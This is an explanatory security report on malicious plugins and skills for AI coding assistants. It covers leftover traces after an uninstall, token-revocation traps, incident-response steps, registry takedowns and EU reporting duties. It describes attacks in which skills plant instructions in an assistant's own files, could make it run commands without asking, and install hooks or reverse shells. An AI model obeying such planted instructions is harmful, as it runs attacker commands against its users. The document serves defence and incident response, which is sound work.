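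For a long series of routine actions, a model is probably the better reviewer, because it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study of testers, the model blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the model had allowed. Model review works best inside a sandbox and on actions that the user can reverse. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

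Having the model refer the hardest cases to a person does not reliably stop excessive actions. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven excessive actions to people, who approved 46% of those requests. Anthropic's reviewer instead blocks some actions outright, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is harder to do by habit than clicking "approve".

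## What does removing a harmful plugin leave behind?

Deleting a plugin from a registry stops people from installing it there, but it doesn't remove copies already installed or recover passwords those copies have sent away. Uninstalling a copy may not make a user much safer, because a harmful plugin can make changes outside its own folder.

### What survives an uninstall

Many companies keep their own store of npm packages to avoid downloading each one every time. npm promptly deleted the command server with the hidden reverse shell, but Checkmarx warned that these private stores could still supply it and advised companies to block it there too.

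Other traces stay on the user's machine:

| What remains | Example | Why uninstalling misses it |
|---|---|---|
| An open connection | A skill for checking betting odds started a reverse shell in the background | The shell can keep running after the assistant has finished |
| A login key | A weather skill tried to add its author's key to those the machine accepts | The operating system keeps the list of keys |
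| A scheduled task | Some skills in the ClawHub campaign set one up to keep contacting the outsider's server | The computer's scheduler runs it |
| Instructions in the assistant's own files | A skill that called itself the first AI religion added reminders to two files | OpenClaw loads these files whenever it runs |
| Start-up hooks | Malware from May 2026 added one to Claude Code | The hook is in the assistant's settings |

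VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes the odds, weather and religion skills. Unit 42 reported the scheduled tasks. Akamai found that the hooks remain after a user uninstalls the npm package that added them.

The instructions in OpenClaw's files are the hardest to notice, because no harmful program has to keep running. The religion skill's author called it benign, but another author could use the same method to tell the assistant to run commands without asking. VirusTotal recommends locking such files by default and reviewing every change, which is less convenient for users who want the assistant to update the files.

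Removing a plugin deletes its code but does not disable any credentials it stole. A copied access token keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

### When revoking a token sets off a trap

Revoking a stolen token immediately is usually good advice, but two campaigns in 2026 made it dangerous. On 4 August, an attacker took over the maintainer's account for keyv and cacheable, two families of npm packages that many other programs depend on. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains how the malware worked. The malware also reached AI assistants through a Claude Code hook that the attacker added to the source project. The hook ran the malware when someone opened the downloaded folder.

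The malware stole credentials and installed a small program that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, as it does after the token is revoked, the program ran whatever instructions the attacker had supplied. In the May campaign, those instructions deleted the user's home folder, according to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*.

Infinum, a software company, first told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs themselves. It then scanned every computer through its device management system and found no infections, so its plan for an infected machine was never tested.

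### The order for a local plugin

The following order, based mainly on Marinho's advice, is for a plugin that has run harmful code on a computer:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it on. This cuts off a reverse shell and stops further theft from the machine. In the keyv case, it also kept the malware from learning that a token no longer worked. Shutting down would erase evidence in the computer's memory.
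2. Copy the logs, the plugin's files and anything it installed, without running any of it. The keyv monitoring program deleted itself within about 24 hours, and its files showed when the theft had begun.
3. Remove the plugin and everything it left behind, including hooks, scheduled tasks, login keys and stored copies of the package. If harmful code definitely ran, reinstalling the whole system is safer, since a list of known traces may be incomplete.
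4. Revoke tokens and replace passwords from a clean machine. Malware on the old machine could steal the new passwords too. Creating a new token isn't enough if the old one still works.
5. Check what the thief did with the credentials, such as publishing packages or opening files in the company's cloud account.

The drawback is that the thief can keep using stolen tokens until step 4. Marinho notes that revoking first had been right in almost every similar incident he had worked on earlier. Disconnecting takes seconds, so it makes sense to do that first in any case, but copying files and reinstalling a system can take hours.

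If a company is certain that every affected machine is offline, it could probably revoke the most dangerous tokens from a clean machine before finishing the clean-up. The keyv trap couldn't have detected the revocation without a connection. But the company may have missed a machine, or the lost connection itself may trigger other malware.

### A remote app needs revocation first

With a remote app, the stolen token may be on the developer's server, so disconnecting the user's computer achieves nothing. Revocation should usually come first:

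| Step | Local plugin | Remote app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disconnect the machine | Revoke the app's access at the service that holds the data |
| 2 | Copy logs and files | Save the service's logs |
| 3 | Remove the plugin and what it installed | Undo changes in the account, such as new sharing or email forwarding |
| 4 | Revoke and replace credentials from a clean machine | Replace any passwords or keys that the app could have read |
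| 5 | Check how the thief used them | Check what the app read and how the thief used it |

Revoking an integration's access before investigating destroys less evidence than removing a plugin from a user's computer might, because the connected service keeps its own logs, as Salesforce did in the Drift theft.

Besides disconnecting the app in the assistant, the user should revoke access at the service itself, such as the calendar provider. Otherwise, an intermediary's own token for the calendar could keep working. If a plugin combines an app with a local server, the user needs to follow the removal steps for both, and can revoke the app's access as soon as the computer is offline.

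### How registries responded

Registries have taken anywhere from hours to months to remove harmful plugins:

| Case | Removal of the listing | Copies already installed |
|---|---|---|
| npm command server, 2025 | Promptly after Checkmarx's report | Organisations had to find them |
| ClawHub campaign, February 2026 | Most skills were still available after several reports | No remote removal reported |
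| OmniCog skill on ClawHub, 2026 | Still available about two months after its disclosure | No remote removal reported |
| Paperclip copies on skills.sh, 2026 | Within 12 hours of Zenity's report | Users had to delete them |
| Fake Moltbot extension for VS Code, 2026 | Quickly, after 21 installations | VS Code's policy is to uninstall them automatically |

During the ClawHub campaign, researcher Paul McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team several times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, McCarty said OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that he had too much else to do. The project then appointed a security representative and promised improvements.

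OpenClaw was uneven in its response to harmful skills. JFrog disclosed the OmniCog skill in March, but Unit 42 found it was still available to download in mid-May. The attacker had padded one file with 22 megabytes of meaningless text, and VirusTotal gave the skill a clean result. After Unit 42 reported OmniCog and four other skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

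None of the published accounts of these cases mentions a registry contacting people who had already installed the plugin. npm may be unable to do this, since people can download public packages without an account. An assistant's maker can more easily warn users of a remote app, because it knows which accounts have connected to the app. For the skills.sh campaign, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported Zenity's warning that users had to remove the skills themselves.

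### Should an assistant be able to disable plugins remotely?

When Microsoft confirms that a Visual Studio Code extension is malicious, it adds the extension to a block list, and the editor automatically uninstalls it. It isn't clear whether assistants such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw can uninstall malicious plugins this way.

Such a switch would reach people who never read security news. For the Paperclip skills, it could have removed copies that otherwise stayed installed until their users learned about the campaign. It could also have kept a plugin from running again while its user decided what to do.

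The main danger is removing a plugin by mistake, as Microsoft's experience shows. On 26 February 2025, it removed Material Theme, a VS Code extension that changes the editor's colours and had nearly 4 million installations, and uninstalled it from millions of editors. It also banned the developer, Mattia Astorino, whose extensions had more than 13 million installations in total. SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports that Microsoft restored the theme two weeks later and apologised.

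Outside researchers had reported the theme as malicious, and Microsoft wrongly agreed after its own investigation. Astorino blamed an outdated component and said he could have fixed the problem in 30 seconds if Microsoft had contacted him. Losing a colour theme is a minor inconvenience, but wrongly removing a plugin that handles a company's customer messages could stop the company's work.

A switch for turning off plugins could also give users false confidence. Uninstalling the fake Moltbot extension, for example, wouldn't have removed ScreenConnect. Deleting a plugin's files could destroy evidence, and anyone who gained control of the switch could use it to turn off security plugins.

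It is probably better to disable the plugin without deleting it, and to tell the user why and which credentials to revoke. Users or their administrators could then restore it after a false alarm. Some would restore a plugin that really was harmful, but disabling it still seems better than leaving it running or removing it without an explanation. If the assistant contacts a remote app through systems run by the assistant's maker, the maker could stop forwarding calls to the app without changing anything on the user's computer.

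### Matching advisories to installed plugins

Organisations can use machine-readable public advisories to look for harmful packages. For example, OSV's *MAL-2025-191788* (2025) covers one of the PyPI packages related to the npm command server. It gives the registry, the package's name, the two affected versions and the reason for the listing, a reverse shell.

To use the advisory, an organisation needs an inventory of the packages on its machines. Its software then compares each package's registry, name and version with those in the advisory. All three matter. For example, a harmless npm package could have the same name as a harmful one on PyPI. Installing a newer version is often enough to fix an ordinary security flaw, but a malicious package may already have given an outsider access, so the organisation should start the full response if it finds a match.

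The inventory also has to include packages that other packages bring in. Many developers had keyv without choosing it because eslint, a popular tool for checking code, depends on it indirectly. By 5 August, public lists covered more than 440 affected packages and over 2,000 versions. Marinho warned that a fixed list would be out of date within hours.

Advisories can also arrive late. The OSV entry's publication date is 13 October 2025, but its earliest import date is 2 December. An organisation that relied only on that database may have had no match for seven weeks.

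Plugins are harder to identify than ordinary packages. Some people run an MCP server without adding it to a project, so it doesn't appear in the project's list of packages. A skill may be only a folder with no registered name or version, and a remote server's code isn't on the organisation's machines. A useful inventory therefore has to cover the assistants' settings, skill folders and connected accounts. Unit 42 publishes hashes of harmful skills, which can identify only exact copies.

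### Who has to report an incident in the EU?

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the European Union. Most of them apply from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain events since 11 September 2026. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market.

One such event is a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The other is a severe incident, which can include one that leads to malicious code running on a user's system. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines:

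| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A fuller notification with an initial assessment |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | A final report on an exploited vulnerability |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A final report on a severe incident |

The reports go to a national response team and ENISA through a single online platform. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Most registries in the cases above don't seem to have done this. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

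Whether these duties apply depends on a person's or organisation's role:

| Role | Does it have to report? |
|---|---|
| Company that commercially supplies a plugin for users' computers | Generally yes |
| Volunteer who publishes a free plugin and makes no money from it | Generally no |
| Operator of a remote server that users only access | Usually no, unless it supports a product that the Act covers |
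| Organisation that gives an open-source project lasting support | Partly |
| Registry that only hosts other people's plugins | No |

A free plugin can still count as commercial if its developer uses it to make money from another service. A company that gives away an MCP server to attract paying customers may therefore have to report, while a hobbyist with the same code might not have to.

Under the Act, some organisations that support open-source projects are "stewards". They must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in developing the software, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development. The foundation behind an open-source assistant could be a steward, depending on its role and whether others are meant to use the software commercially.

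A registry that does more than host software may count as a distributor. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, distributors have no direct duty to make these reports unless the law treats them as manufacturers. The law treats a company as a manufacturer if it sells someone else's plugin under its own name. From December 2027, distributors will also have to tell manufacturers about vulnerabilities they learn of, and alert the authorities to significant risks. If the manufacturer is the attacker, only the duty to alert the authorities is likely to help.

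The tampered Claude Code extension appeared seven weeks after the reporting duties began. It put malicious code on users' machines, so it resembles the severe incidents the Act describes. But it isn't clear who counts as the manufacturer of a tampered copy in another company's marketplace. The Plugin4Shell flaw probably didn't require a report when AIR disclosed it, since there was no public evidence that attackers were exploiting it.

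Anyone can report voluntarily, including a researcher who finds a harmful plugin. If the report concerns an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the national team must inform the manufacturer.

A company that uses a harmful plugin may also have duties under other laws. If the office manager's assistant sent the salary list to an outsider, an employer in the EU would generally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it. It would also have to tell the employees if the risk to them was high. Banks and operators of essential services can have further duties, some with shorter deadlines.
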